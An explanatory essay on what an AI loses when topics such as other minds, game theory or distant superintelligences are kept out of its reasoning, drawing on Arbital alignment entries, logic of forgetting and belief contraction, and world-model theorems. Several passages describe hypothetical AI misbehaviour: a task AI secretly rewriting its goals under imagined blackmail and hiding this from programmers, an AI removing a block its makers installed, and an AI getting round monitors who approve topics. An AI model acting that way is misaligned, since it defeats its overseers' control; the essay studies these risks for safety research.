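# The competence cost of excluding knowledge domains from a general AI

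## What it means to keep a topic out of an AI's reasoning

A general AI can learn most kinds of intellectual work, as a capable person can, whereas a chess program or a spam filter does one job. Some proposals for making a general AI safe restrict what it thinks about. Its builders would leave it ignorant of certain topics, or stop it from reasoning about them, because they expect those topics to cause trouble and do not expect the AI to need them for its work. The candidates include game theory, decision theory, the minds of other agents, AI itself, and very powerful minds elsewhere in the universe. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how much other ability the AI loses with the topic, and on whether the exclusion lasts.

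Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the fullest version of the idea between 2015 and 2022. Much of it appeared on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with a large section on AI alignment, the problem of building advanced AI that is safe to run.

### The task AI and epistemic exclusion

Yudkowsky had in mind a task AI, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes as an AI that follows a series of human orders rather than pursuing long-term goals on its own authority. Each order is limited in scope, meaning that the AI can complete it with a bounded amount of effort and resources and gains nothing from further effort. "Paint this car pink" is such an order, but "Make the world better" is not, because there is always more to do. A task AI can stop to ask its users what they meant. It also does not need to be as powerful as possible, so its builders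 can in principle leave some abilities out. Arbital says that moving from an autonomous AI to a task AI might only take the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, defined the term as a hypothetical limit that prevents an AI from modelling some particular part of physical or mathematical reality, or restricts it to a class of models that predict that part less well than the best achievable. To model something is to hold an internal picture of it that can be used to predict its behaviour. An AI that predicted people only from simple regularities in their behaviour, with no picture of their thoughts, would therefore also be under an epistemic exclusion. If an AI can inspect and rewrite itself, it must also not want to model the excluded part, or it will undo the limit.

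Yudkowsky wrote at the time that nobody had investigated how to keep a topic out of an AI's reasoning in a way that would survive the AI revising itself. Excluding a fact is difficult because most facts are linked to many others. He illustrated this with an AI that must never know what is in a certain basement and a mathematician that must never know whether 333 is prime.

A related but more sweeping idea appears in fiction. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky (2022) announced that he was drafting a list of principles for a limited AI as part of a novel he was co-writing, and invited readers to try to write a better one before he published his. (Corrigibility is, roughly, an AI's willingness to let its makers correct it or switch it off.) The list itself is in the novel rather than the post. In the story, an invented civilisation called dath ilan has worked out in advance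 how it would build such an AI in an emergency. A reader reposted the list as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*.

The list does propose keeping reasoning inside separate domains, which it calls "Domaining". The AI should figure out only what it needs for its task, think about separate fields separately where it can, and run most of its searches inside one field at a time. For example, an AI that is working out how to build part of a molecular machine should not be reasoning about its operators while it does so. The list's rationale is that many of the threats come from reasoning across fields. Domaining therefore restricts combining topics rather than any single topic. An AI built this way might know both chemistry and psychology and still fail at a problem that needs the two together, such as why patients stop taking a drug. The list gives no method for keeping the fields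 separate.

### Why exclude distant superintelligences

A distant superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, far more capable than any human, that exists somewhere an AI on Earth will never make contact with, such as another galaxy or outside a simulation in which the AI is running. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* lists four ways that an AI's own thinking about such a mind could harm people on Earth.

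One risk is that the AI ends up with a hostile mind inside it. To predict in detail what a mind will do, an AI may have to run something that works much like that mind, and a simulated superintelligence might escape the part of the system meant to contain it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the entry that he found this "really unconcerning", partly because an AI with that much computing power would already have to judge how robust its own thinking is. Yudkowsky answered that a task AI is unusually exposed because it is designed to use only a fraction of its power, so a smaller, hostile mind inside it without that restraint could do a great deal with the rest.

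Coercion through beliefs about being simulated takes more steps. Suppose the AI's goals refer to whatever causes its sensations, so that it aims to do what the people behind the keystrokes want. A distant superintelligence could run a great many simulated AIs that the real one cannot tell apart from itself. With a million copies and one original, and every candidate equally likely, the AI would put its chance of being the original at about one in a million. The likeliest author of the keystrokes is then the simulator, and the simulator decides what that author wants. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, gives the conditions under which this would work by default:

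- the AI explains its sensations by asking where in the world a thing like itself might be sitting;
- it expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to use a logical decision theory, a type of theory explained below;
- beliefs about its surroundings can redirect its goals.

Christiano had noticed this problem but did not think exclusion was the remedy. In the discussion under Arbital's copy of the same entry, he argued that an AI which kept predicting it was in a simulation, and kept turning out to be wrong, ought to learn to stop. He saw counting every copy as equally likely as already a failure of learning. Yudkowsky objected that the belief might be true, because simulating an early AI takes so little compute that a distant superintelligence might do it.

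An AI can be blackmailed without receiving a message if it works out what a hostile mind would threaten to do, takes the threat seriously, and gives in. In Arbital's example, the task AI concludes that an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips will do something terrible unless the task AI rewrites its own goals to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. Whether the threat works depends on how the task AI makes decisions, since nobody has a reason to threaten an AI whose policy is to ignore such threats.

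The last danger is to the simulated beings themselves. Arbital's *Mindcrime* takes its title from philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for moral harm that happens inside an AI's own computations. An AI that simulated an alien civilisation in enough detail might create conscious inhabitants, and might make and delete them in enormous numbers. They could suffer even if the AI obeyed its operators perfectly.

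None of the four arguments rests on an experiment, and when Yudkowsky and Christiano debated them, the systems in question did not exist. The case for exclusion is therefore that caution favors leaving out a topic that is useless to the AI and might be disastrous.

### Two claims about the price

According to Arbital, no known task requires a task AI to think about distant superintelligences. This is hard to dispute for the usual examples, such as curing a disease or painting a car. But Arbital also says that a sufficiently advanced AI would come to the subject unprompted, for instance while considering the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of anyone else in such a large and old universe. An exclusion would therefore have to keep the AI off the subject even when its own reasoning leads there.

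A few writers see a use for AI reasoning about simulators or other greater powers. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, an essay on using simulation arguments to influence AI, traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and argues that humans should use it on a hostile AI. Such an argument would not sway an AI that never considers simulators. Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* suggests that humanity probably lives among far greater powers, perhaps civilisations or simulators, and should create AI with some humility towards them. Neither view does much to weaken the claim about tasks, because the humans who set a task AI's orders could reserve such questions for themselves.

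Yudkowsky also argued that in most practical cases a topic is excluded for a reason, so some level of exclusion is good enough. That level might not require zero predictive accuracy about the excluded topic and maximum accuracy about everything else. A task AI could know that people write novels about aliens, provided it never builds a detailed model of an alien. How much knowledge is tolerable probably depends on the danger. A sketchy idea of an alien is unlikely to contain a conscious being or a mind able to escape, but it might be enough to support a threat.

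### From distant minds to four broader topics

Arbital notes that the scenario is harmless to the extent that an AI cannot model a dangerous mind or consider logical decision theories. The dangerous thoughts come from general abilities applied to an unusual object, so a designer can try to keep the AI from thinking about that object or can weaken the abilities themselves, which widens the exclusion. These abilities fall under four topics.

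Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The relevant theories here are logical decision theories, under which an agent should treat its choice as the result of a calculation that may also be running elsewhere, in a copy of the agent or in someone's prediction of it, and choose as though it were determining the result everywhere the calculation runs. Game theory covers situations in which the outcome for each party depends on what the others do, such as bargaining, auctions and threats. The topic of other minds covers what other agents believe, want and intend; psychologists call the ability to work this out theory of mind. The topic of AI itself covers how AI systems work, how people train and oversee them, and an AI's knowledge that it is an AI.

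The dangers above draw on all four. Coercion by simulation requires an AI that reasons about what kind of thing it is, what a simulator wants, and how choices can be linked between agents that have no contact. Blackmail is a problem in game theory. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* therefore recommends the wide version. After describing an AI that worries about hostile aliens, it advises against modelling other minds at all, since that rule also covers the aliens.

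Excluding a wide domain could make an AI much less competent. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, which discusses AI designs without detailed models of people, suggests that excluding distant civilisations might require few changes to the rest of the AI's knowledge, because we see no aliens that other facts could depend on. But it calls limiting what the AI understands about cognitive science, other minds, its programmers and itself "a very severe restriction". Christiano, commenting there, thought it would be shocking if people accepted so large a loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists substantial capability gains and the modelling of distant superintelligences among the possible results of modelling other agents' psychology. Yudkowsky and Christiano made these judgements when nobody had measured any of these effects.

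### Three parts of the competence cost

The competence cost of an exclusion is the ability an AI loses because of it. Most visibly, the AI loses tasks that need the excluded topic. For example, an AI with no game theory cannot design an auction. An AI that cannot think about other minds has trouble even with a toaster's instructions because, as Arbital observes, reading them involves working out what the writer meant.

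Collateral loss is damage to subjects the builders meant to keep. Yudkowsky (2017) explains in *Limited AGI* why they should expect some. A general AI does not have separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its builders cannot simply give it a different level of ability in each. If it uses the same internal machinery to predict a poker opponent and a confused customer, weakening that machinery for poker may also weaken it for customer service. The extent of this loss is an empirical question, and it may well differ between excluding a body of facts, such as the biology of viruses, and excluding a way of reasoning.

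Keeping a topic out also takes continuing effort. Arbital describes a scheme in which human monitors must approve each new subject before the AI may think about it, and they would never approve distant superintelligences. The scheme works only while the monitors stay vigilant and the AI finds no way around the list of approved subjects. It becomes impractical if the AI asks to model people in some new setting once per second, which would mean 86,400 requests a day.

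A designer can probably choose between giving up more tasks and monitoring the AI more closely. A narrow exclusion gives up few tasks, but someone has to monitor the AI because it can still reach the topic by itself. Removing a whole way of reasoning would require less monitoring but leave the AI unable to do far more tasks.

### Lacking knowledge, leaving it unused, being unable to work it out

An AI that "does not think about X" may never have been taught about X, may know about X but be told not to use that knowledge, or may never have been taught about X but still be able to infer it from other things it knows. A dependable exclusion has to prevent that inference too. Doing so is likely to reduce competence the most, because the only sure way to stop an AI from drawing a conclusion is to remove the premises or its ability to reason from them.

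Current methods fit some of these cases better than others. Most of today's general AI systems are built around large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training on chosen examples or feedback that shapes how the model behaves. Pretraining filtering removes documents on a topic before pretraining, so the model never trains on them. Unlearning alters a finished model to remove particular knowledge while keeping the rest.

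Filtering training data aims to produce a model that lacks the excluded knowledge. Fine-tuning a model to refuse questions about a topic typically leaves the knowledge in the model but stops it from being used. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge, but a model may still contain the answers after it stops giving them. None of these methods directly prevents a model from working out the excluded knowledge from what remains, which is called rederivation.

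A capable AI might also have a motive to undo the exclusion. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* imagines a task AI that notices a strange block whenever it tries to think about distant superintelligences. It guesses that its makers installed the block to protect it. But it cannot rule out that an alien mind has already corrupted it, installed the block to hide the corruption, and is now posing as humanity. Loyalty to its real makers therefore gives it a reason to remove the block. The essay acknowledges that this is a single scenario, and it offers no method for building its own alternative, an AI that can think about such minds safely. The scenario also assumes that the AI can examine and change its own workings and already has the concept of a distant superintelligence. An AI that had never encountered the concept would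 have no block to notice. Christiano doubted that an AI would remain unaware of such ideas. If humans can imagine these scenarios, he wrote under Arbital's copy of the entry on simulation, it seems "pretty futile" to try to keep sophisticated AI systems from considering them.

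## Evidence from logic: what must go when one topic is removed

The basement puzzle and the puzzle of the mathematician who must not learn whether 333 is prime are hard for different reasons. Yudkowsky expected simple solutions to the basement puzzle to fail because the AI, to predict everything else accurately, would build something that served as a model of the basement without technically being one. In the 333 puzzle, ordinary arithmetic reveals the answer. The mathematician might have to ignore "casting out nines", an old way of checking sums by adding up digits, whenever 333 appeared. It is also unclear what should happen when somebody asks for 3 × (100 + 10 + 1).

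Logicians have studied both problems, mostly for other reasons. Eiter and Kern-Isberner, in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*, distinguish forgetting from contraction. Forgetting removes part of a reasoner's vocabulary, so that the reasoner can no longer express anything about the topic. Contraction keeps the vocabulary but stops the reasoner from deriving one particular statement. In a body of knowledge about food and drink, removing everything about white wine is forgetting, while removing only the claim that white wine goes with fish is contraction. Excluding game theory seems to be forgetting, while the 333 puzzle requires contraction.

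### Forgetting a term

To forget a term, a reasoner keeps every consequence of its theory that does not use the term, and nothing else. Delgrande (2017), in *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, proposes this definition for any logic that has a clear notion of what follows from what. For statements that are simply true or false, George Boole gave a way to calculate the result in 1854, and Lin and Reiter (1994), in *Forget It!*, extended the idea to statements about objects and relations. Boole's method writes the theory T out twice, once with "true" in place of the forgotten statement q and once with "false", and joins the two copies with "or":

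forget(T, q) = T[q/true] OR T[q/false]

Someone with no access to q knows only that T holds for one of its two values, which is what the formula expresses.

Suppose that T consists of two rules about competing firms:

- p implies q: if a firm cuts its price, its rival expects a price war;
- q implies r: if the rival expects a price war, the rival cuts its price too.

With q set to true, the first rule holds automatically and the second reduces to r. With q set to false, the first reduces to "not p" and the second holds automatically. The result is "r or not p", which is equivalent to "p implies r". An AI with this theory cannot represent what the rival expects, but it still predicts the rival's price cut.

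Lin and Reiter's work implies that after a reasoner forgets a term, a statement that does not mention that term follows from the new theory exactly when it followed from the old one. The order in which a reasoner forgets several terms makes no difference.

The guarantee that has made exclusion look almost harmless so far covers only a theory that has stopped growing. Suppose the AI later learns that a leaked memo will make the rival expect a price war. An AI that still has q can conclude that the memo will bring a price cut, but one that has already forgotten q cannot record the memo's effect on the rival. It therefore misses the prediction, although the prediction is only about memos and prices. An AI without q would keep missing predictions this way in unfamiliar surroundings. It also could not help a firm convince its rival that no price war was coming.

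Forgetting a topic can also destroy knowledge that only partly concerns it. Lin and Reiter considered someone who knows that at least one of these is true: John is a student, Joe is a student, or John is a teacher. Forgetting the concept of a student removes the whole statement, including the part about teaching.

### When the remainder grows or has no finite form

Boole's formula can double the theory's size for each term forgotten, so forgetting twenty terms could produce about a million copies of the theory. Usually many of the copies simplify, as they did with the two firms, but *Common equivalence and size after forgetting* (2020) includes a proof that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable, even for simple rules of the form "if these things hold, then that holds".

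Such a case is easy to construct about other minds. Suppose a rival retaliates if it holds ten particular beliefs, and each belief has its own pair of events, either of which would produce it. Describing this takes 21 rules, two for each belief and one for the retaliation. Without mentioning the beliefs, it takes 1,024 rules, one for each combination of events that would produce all ten. *One head is better than two* (2020) identifies a restricted class of rules for which this growth stays manageable. In general, though, *The ghosts of forgotten things* (2020) reports that even deciding whether a short version without the beliefs exists can be computationally hard.

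New terms can shrink the result. In the example, ten new terms, each meaning "one or the other of these two events has happened", would bring the AI back to 21 rules. But these terms would serve exactly the same function as the rival's ten beliefs. An AI that has to store its knowledge compactly therefore has a reason to reinvent what it forgot, much as Yudkowsky expected with the basement.

In richer languages, what remains after a topic is removed may be impossible to state finitely in the same language. First-order logic is the standard language for reasoning about objects with "all" and "some". *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) describes a theory in which objects stand in a line that has no last member. It follows that there are at least two objects, at least three, and so on. If a reasoner forgets the ordering, all of those consequences should remain, but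 no single first-order sentence without the ordering captures them all. Lin and Reiter's general method avoids the infinite list by moving to a stronger logic and asserting that *some* relation exists that behaves as the forgotten one did. The result is finite, but it keeps an unnamed placeholder for the missing concept.

The same problem arises in description logics, the restricted languages people use to write large medical and biological terminologies for computers. Jung and Knorr (2025) write in *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* that a finite result of forgetting is "by no means guaranteed" there. *Computation and Size of Interpolants for Hybrid Modal Logics* (2026) reports the stronger negative finding that, for a family of languages inside first-order logic, no algorithm can always tell whether a finite result exists.

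In some logics, a finite result always exists. *Uniform Interpolation in Distributed Knowledge Modal Logics* (2026) covers six of them, which describe what groups of agents know when they pool their information. The subject is close to "other minds", but the reasoner forgets a fact that agents might know and goes on reasoning about agents and their knowledge as before.

These are mostly worst-case results, and the theory a working AI needs might be much easier to trim. But they rule out a general procedure that removes any chosen topic and always leaves a compact theory of everything else.

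### Giving up one belief

Forgetting does not solve the 333 puzzle. A mathematician who forgot the concept "prime" would lose it for every number. Forgetting the name "333" would remove too little. In logic, forgetting a named individual means replacing its name with "something", so the mathematician would still know that 3 × 111 equals some number and that this number is not prime.

Solving the puzzle requires a way to give up one conclusion. Hansson introduced one in *Kernel contraction* (1994), and Fermé, Saez and Sanz restate its definitions. A kernel for a conclusion is a set of beliefs that implies it but would no longer do so if any member were missing. A conclusion may have many kernels. To stop believing it, a reasoner must drop at least one member of every kernel, because any kernel left whole would still imply it.

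Take a mathematician with four relevant beliefs:

1. If the digits of a number add up to a multiple of 3, the number is divisible by 3.
2. The digits of 333 add up to 9, which is a multiple of 3.
3. 333 = 3 × 111.
4. A number with a divisor other than 1 and itself is not prime.

There are two kernels for "333 is not prime". Beliefs 1, 2 and 4 form one, and beliefs 3 and 4 form the other. Dropping belief 4 breaks both, but it also leaves the mathematician unable to show that any number is not prime. The alternative is to drop belief 3 and either belief 1 or belief 2. Without belief 1, the digit-sum rule, the mathematician can no longer see at a glance that 471 is divisible by 3. Without belief 2, the mathematician cannot add three threes.

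A real mathematician knows far more than this and so has far more kernels. They also know that 333 is 9 × 37, and that it is the sum of 300 and 33, which are both multiples of 3. The digit-sum rule itself follows from simpler facts. Since 100 is 99 + 1 and 10 is 9 + 1, 333 must be a multiple of 9 plus the sum of its digits. A mathematician who forgot the rule could work it out again in a minute. The ordinary axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove that 333 is not prime, so a mathematician can only become unable to prove it by abandoning or weakening at least one of those axioms.

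A designer might try an exception instead, and let the digit-sum rule apply to every number but 333. Whether this spares the other numbers depends partly on how the reasoner stores its beliefs. Theories of belief change usually assume that a reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Such a reasoner already believes the weaker rule with the exception, and can keep it after giving up the full rule. Hansson's *In defense of base contraction* (1992) argues for representing beliefs as a limited set from which the reasoner derives the rest. If the digit-sum rule is one item in that set, dropping it removes the rule for every other number too, unless someone adds the weaker rule by hand. Addition would also need an exception, because the mathematician knows that 330 is a multiple of 3 and can add 3 to it.

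Decision theory and game theory resemble the 333 puzzle more than the basement, because much of each is mathematics. An AI that can work out the best price for one firm can do the same for its rival. If it then finds a pair of prices that are each the best reply to the other, it has found a Nash equilibrium, even if no one taught it the term. Preventing an AI with strong general mathematics from doing this would mean interfering with calculations it needs for ordinary work.

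### Rebuilding the basement under another name

The outcome here depends on what else the AI knows, because arithmetic does not determine what is in a basement. A theorem by the logician Evert Beth gives the exact condition for first-order theories. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2026) states it using two kinds of definition. A theory defines a term implicitly if any two situations that fit the theory, and agree on everything its other terms describe, must also agree on that term. It defines a term explicitly if it implies a statement of the form "x is in the basement if and only if ...", completed using only the other terms. An explicit definition clearly fixes the term, and Beth proved the converse, that whenever the other terms fix it, the theory also defines it explicitly.

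Suppose a designer deletes the term "in the basement" from an AI's vocabulary and leaves the rest of its knowledge intact. If that knowledge settles what is in the basement, some description in the permitted terms picks out exactly the same things. It might be "delivered to the house, never taken away, and not on any upper floor". Logical forgetting preserves every consequence in the permitted terms, so the AI loses only the label and still knows everything it knew about the things that fit this description.

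In mathematics, for example, someone who may not use "less than" for real numbers can still express it through addition and multiplication. The number a is less than b exactly when b equals a plus the square of some nonzero real number.

No exact definition is possible if two situations could match in every other respect and still differ in the basement. The AI might still guess well, though. Van Benthem observes that there are many degrees of correlation between complete dependence and complete independence, and asks whether Beth's theorem has a softer version in which definitions hold with exceptions or only probably. Designers would probably find that version more useful, since most evidence about a real basement also holds with exceptions or only probably.

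Beth's theorem may also matter for excluding knowledge of other minds. Many philosophers hold that mental states supervene on physical ones, meaning that two situations that are physically identical must also be mentally identical. Van Benthem points out that this resembles implicit definability. If an AI had a first-order theory of the physical world that fixed the mental facts in this way, every mental term would have a definition in physical terms, and deleting the psychological vocabulary would not stop the AI from describing minds. The theorem does not guarantee that these definitions are short enough to use, and a definition of a grudge in terms of neurons might be far too long for any AI to find.

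The easiest topics to remove are those with no connection to anything else. Parikh (2011), in *Beth definability, interpolation and language splitting*, studied when a theory divides into parts that share no vocabulary, and van Benthem reports that every theory with a finite vocabulary has a unique finest division of this kind. If a topic fills one of the parts, a reasoner can drop it and leave the others untouched. Arbital suggests that excluding distant civilisations would require few other changes, which amounts to claiming that the topic is nearly separate in this sense. It is hard to see how the topic of other minds could be nearly separate, because law, medicine and trade all use words such as "wants", "expects" and "knows".

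### Hempel's dilemma

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about removing terms for things that nobody observes directly, such as magnetic fields in physics or drives in psychology. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, examined an argument that science does not need such terms. According to this argument, if the terms serve their purpose, they link one set of observations to another, and a law that connects the observations directly would work as well. If they do not serve their purpose, they are unnecessary anyway.

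The same argument would imply that an AI loses little competence when knowledge of other minds is excluded. It could predict the prices of a firm's rival from the firm's own prices, without considering what the rival is thinking.

William Craig proved a theorem that supports the first half of the argument. Take any theory whose consequences a machine could list one by one, and divide its vocabulary into permitted and forbidden terms. There is then a second theory that uses only the permitted terms and has exactly the same consequences in those terms. Ketland explains the proof in *Craig's Theorem*. The machine's list of permitted consequences cannot itself serve as the axioms, because it must be possible to check whether a sentence is an axiom, and a sentence not yet on the list might appear later. Craig instead writes the first consequence once, the second twice joined by "and", the third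 three times, and so on. To check a sentence, one counts the repetitions, runs the machine to that point in the list, and compares. Repeating a sentence does not change its meaning, so the new axioms imply exactly what the list did.

Craig's method always produces infinitely many axioms, so his theorem is consistent with the cases in which forgetting has no finite result. Hempel thought the resulting system would be "practically unmanageable". Ketland adds that it is parasitic on the original theory, because generating the axioms requires that theory, including its forbidden terms. An AI that had never learned about other minds therefore could not produce the substitute itself, and someone who understood them would have to supply it.

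Hempel also argued that the substitute would lose predictions. His example is a small theory in which "white phosphorus" and "ignition temperature" are theoretical terms. According to the theory, white phosphorus smells like garlic, burns the skin, and dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether. It also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, so it bursts into flame in warmer air. Even together, the five signs do not prove that a sample is white phosphorus, so no observation about a sample logically implies any other. If a reasoner forgets the two theoretical terms, only logical truths remain. But a chemist who found all five signs in one sample would conclude that it was probably white phosphorus and would keep it cool. The full theory supports the prediction that the sample would ignite above 30°C, without proving it, and Craig's substitute does not support it at all.

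In the price example, the forecast survived because the firm's price cut alone guaranteed the rival's expectation. Real knowledge of other people is usually more like the phosphorus case. A curt reply, a missed payment and a request for a copy of the contract might each have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that a customer is about to leave. The concept of a dissatisfied person connects these signs to that forecast.

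*Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism*, a dissertation, disputes Hempel's conclusion. It rejects the claim that Craig's method loses inductive power, but accepts that the method can lose explanatory power under any of ten accounts of explanation. A practical reply to Hempel is that an AI with records of thousands of samples could learn directly that substances with those five signs tend to catch fire, without needing the concept of white phosphorus. But this works only where the records exist. The concept is most useful for the first sample that anyone warms, because it lets the AI apply knowledge gained elsewhere.

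Hempel made a related point about temperature. A scientist who defines temperature as the reading on a mercury thermometer needs a new definition above mercury's boiling point, while one who treats the reading as only one sign of temperature can add other instruments that work there. Hempel thought theoretical terms helped scientists extend their theories in this way, though he did not regard this as a logical proof that the terms are indispensable. If the same holds for the concept of other minds, an AI without it would probably do well enough in routine dealings with people but fail more often in new ones.

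### From sentences to trained networks

All of these results assume that someone can write the AI's beliefs down as sentences. Delgrande's definition of forgetting also assumes that the AI believes everything those sentences imply. Trained networks satisfy neither assumption. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of weights, and nobody can identify the ones that hold the digit-sum rule in order to remove it. A model may also have learned that 333 is 3 × 111 and what a prime number is, without inferring that 333 is not prime.

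Logic is too pessimistic about exclusion when a model reasons weakly, because the model may not deduce an excluded fact even when it holds all the beliefs needed to do so. That protection shrinks as models reason better. Logic is also too optimistic in assuming that a designer can remove one belief and leave its neighbours exactly as they were, since changing a network's weights can affect knowledge that has no logical connection to the target. Researchers have to test by experiment whether a network that has unlearned a fact can still deduce it from others.

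## Theory about agents: can a capable AI do without models of other minds?

One line of theory infers what an agent must know from what it can do. It suits trained networks better than the logicians' approach, which starts from what a reasoner believes, because it does not require knowledge to take the form of sentences. If an AI makes good choices across a wide enough range of situations, an observer could in principle reconstruct a model of its surroundings from those choices alone. The AI must then hold that information in some form, even if its builders tried to leave it out.

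### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that makes a single decision in a world of variables that cause one another. The agent is told of a change to the world, such as one variable being fixed at a new value, and must then decide well without retraining. Its regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible.

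Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has zero regret after every such change, and after every random mixture of changes, an observer could work out a complete causal model from the agent's decisions. The model shows which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. It covers every variable that influences the agent's results, including those the agent never sees. If the agent has some regret, the model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small, and it may omit weak causal links.

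The observer finds the mixture of changes at which the agent's decision switches. For example, suppose an AI decides whether to offer customers a discount. An offer gains 3 if the customer was about to leave and loses 1 otherwise, and making no offer gains nothing. If p is the share of customers about to leave, offers are worthwhile on average when 3p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above one quarter. The observer then tells the AI that a rival has won over a random fraction q of the customers, who will all leave. This raises the share about to leave to q + (1 − q)p. If the AI starts making offers when q passes one sixth, that share must equal one quarter at that point, so p = 0.1. The observer has learned from the AI's decisions alone that a tenth of its customers were already about to leave.

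With enough mixtures, the observer can also recover indirect causes. If grudges make customers leave, and the AI copes with every change to those grudges, its decisions must reflect how grudges arise and what they lead to.

The theorem fails in a few environments where a variable's effects on the average result cancel out. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the parts of the world that determine its results. In the example, a discount does not change whether the customer *was* about to leave. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the result to sequences of decisions without this assumption.

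The theorem assumes that the agent must cope with changes to *every* variable, and this is the condition that matters most for exclusion. An AI that has to cope with fewer changes may need only part of the model, and it can do without knowledge of anything that doesn't affect its results. Distant civilisations don't affect whether a car comes out pink, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt Arbital's claim that a task AI can leave them out.

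Knowledge of people is harder to exclude, but how much of it an AI needs depends on the job. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. To judge their risks without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. If the risks also depend on whether patients take their pills at home, the doctor needs to know what makes patients stop taking them.

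### How accurate the knowledge has to be

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the agent's goals and kept the environment the same. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. At each step the agent sees the current state and chooses from at least two actions, and the environment moves to a new state according to probabilities that never change.

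A goal in this setting is a series of subgoals, or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine step by step or else find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest series. If an agent is reasonably good at all goals up to a certain depth, its choices determine an estimate of every transition probability in the environment, with an error of at most

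|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ is the estimate an observer can extract from the agent's choices. The agent can handle goals up to depth n, where n must be more than 1. The failure rate δ is measured relative to the best possible agent. If δ = 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth n.

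Suppose a late delivery leads to a complaint one time in five, so P = 0.2, and an AI handles goals of up to n = 251 subgoals with δ = 0.2. Then 2P(1 − P) is 0.32, and (n − 1)(1 − δ) is 250 × 0.8, or 200. The margin is the square root of 0.32/200, or 0.04, so the estimate of the chance of a complaint implied by the AI's choices must be between 0.16 and 0.24. If the AI could handle only 11 subgoals, the margin would be 0.2, and an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound.

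Even an agent that often fails needs accurate knowledge to carry out long plans. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it can maintain that rate on goals with 2,001 subgoals, the margin is again 0.04.

Rare events are different because the margin can exceed their probability. If one late delivery in a thousand leads to a lawsuit, the margin for the AI with 251 subgoals is about 0.003, three times the probability, so that AI need not know that customers ever sue. By this measure, excluding a topic that seldom affects the outcome might therefore reduce competence only slightly. But the measure counts only how often the agent reaches its goals, and a rare failure can be serious.

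The observer extracts the estimates by giving the agent goals that it can reach in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice indicates which way is more likely to work, and a series of choices narrows down the probability. The proof requires the agent to be competent at only n of these goals, so a fairly small set of simple tasks can force an agent to learn how its environment works.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. They trained the agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. A simplified version of their algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. The result is encouraging for the theory, but the environment was far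 simpler than any that contains people.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

The requirement does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that if all that is known about an agent is that it is optimal at goals it must reach with its next action, an observer can learn nothing about any transition probability from its choices. The agent's choice between two actions shows only which is better, because it would choose the same action whether the chances of success were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

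A designer might try to use this exemption by building an AI that drafts one reply to a customer and aims only to make it look good to a supervisor. That AI would not have to know how customers behave over the following month, but someone else would then have to plan the month. Most tasks people want from a general AI take many steps. That includes the tasks given to a task AI, because its orders limit how much it does, not how many steps it takes. The theorem also concerns only what the agent *needs* to know. A language model trained on millions of conversations has learned a lot about people whether or not its job requires it.

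### Knowing what people do and knowing what they think

An AI can predict that customers will complain about one in five late deliveries without knowing anything about their thoughts. An epistemic exclusion can permit this kind of behavioural model. So even if the 2025 theorem applied to an AI working among people, it would not show that the AI needs to understand them.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, but beliefs and intentions are hidden. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an agent must learn about hidden variables. The 2024 theorem covers hidden causes, but only for an agent that copes with changes to them. Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

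For instance, customers who distrust a firm may also tend to pay late. An AI can use this pattern to pursue new goals among the same customers without knowing which causes which. If the firm tightens its payment rules, the AI has to know whether distrust makes customers pay late or disputes over late payment make them distrustful.

Other agents also learn, which breaks the assumption that the environment's probabilities never change. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a basic difficulty in training several agents together, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. For example, customers who discover that complaining earns a refund will complain more often. An AI that remembers only the old complaint rate will underestimate the new one, and it may have caused the increase itself by giving refunds.

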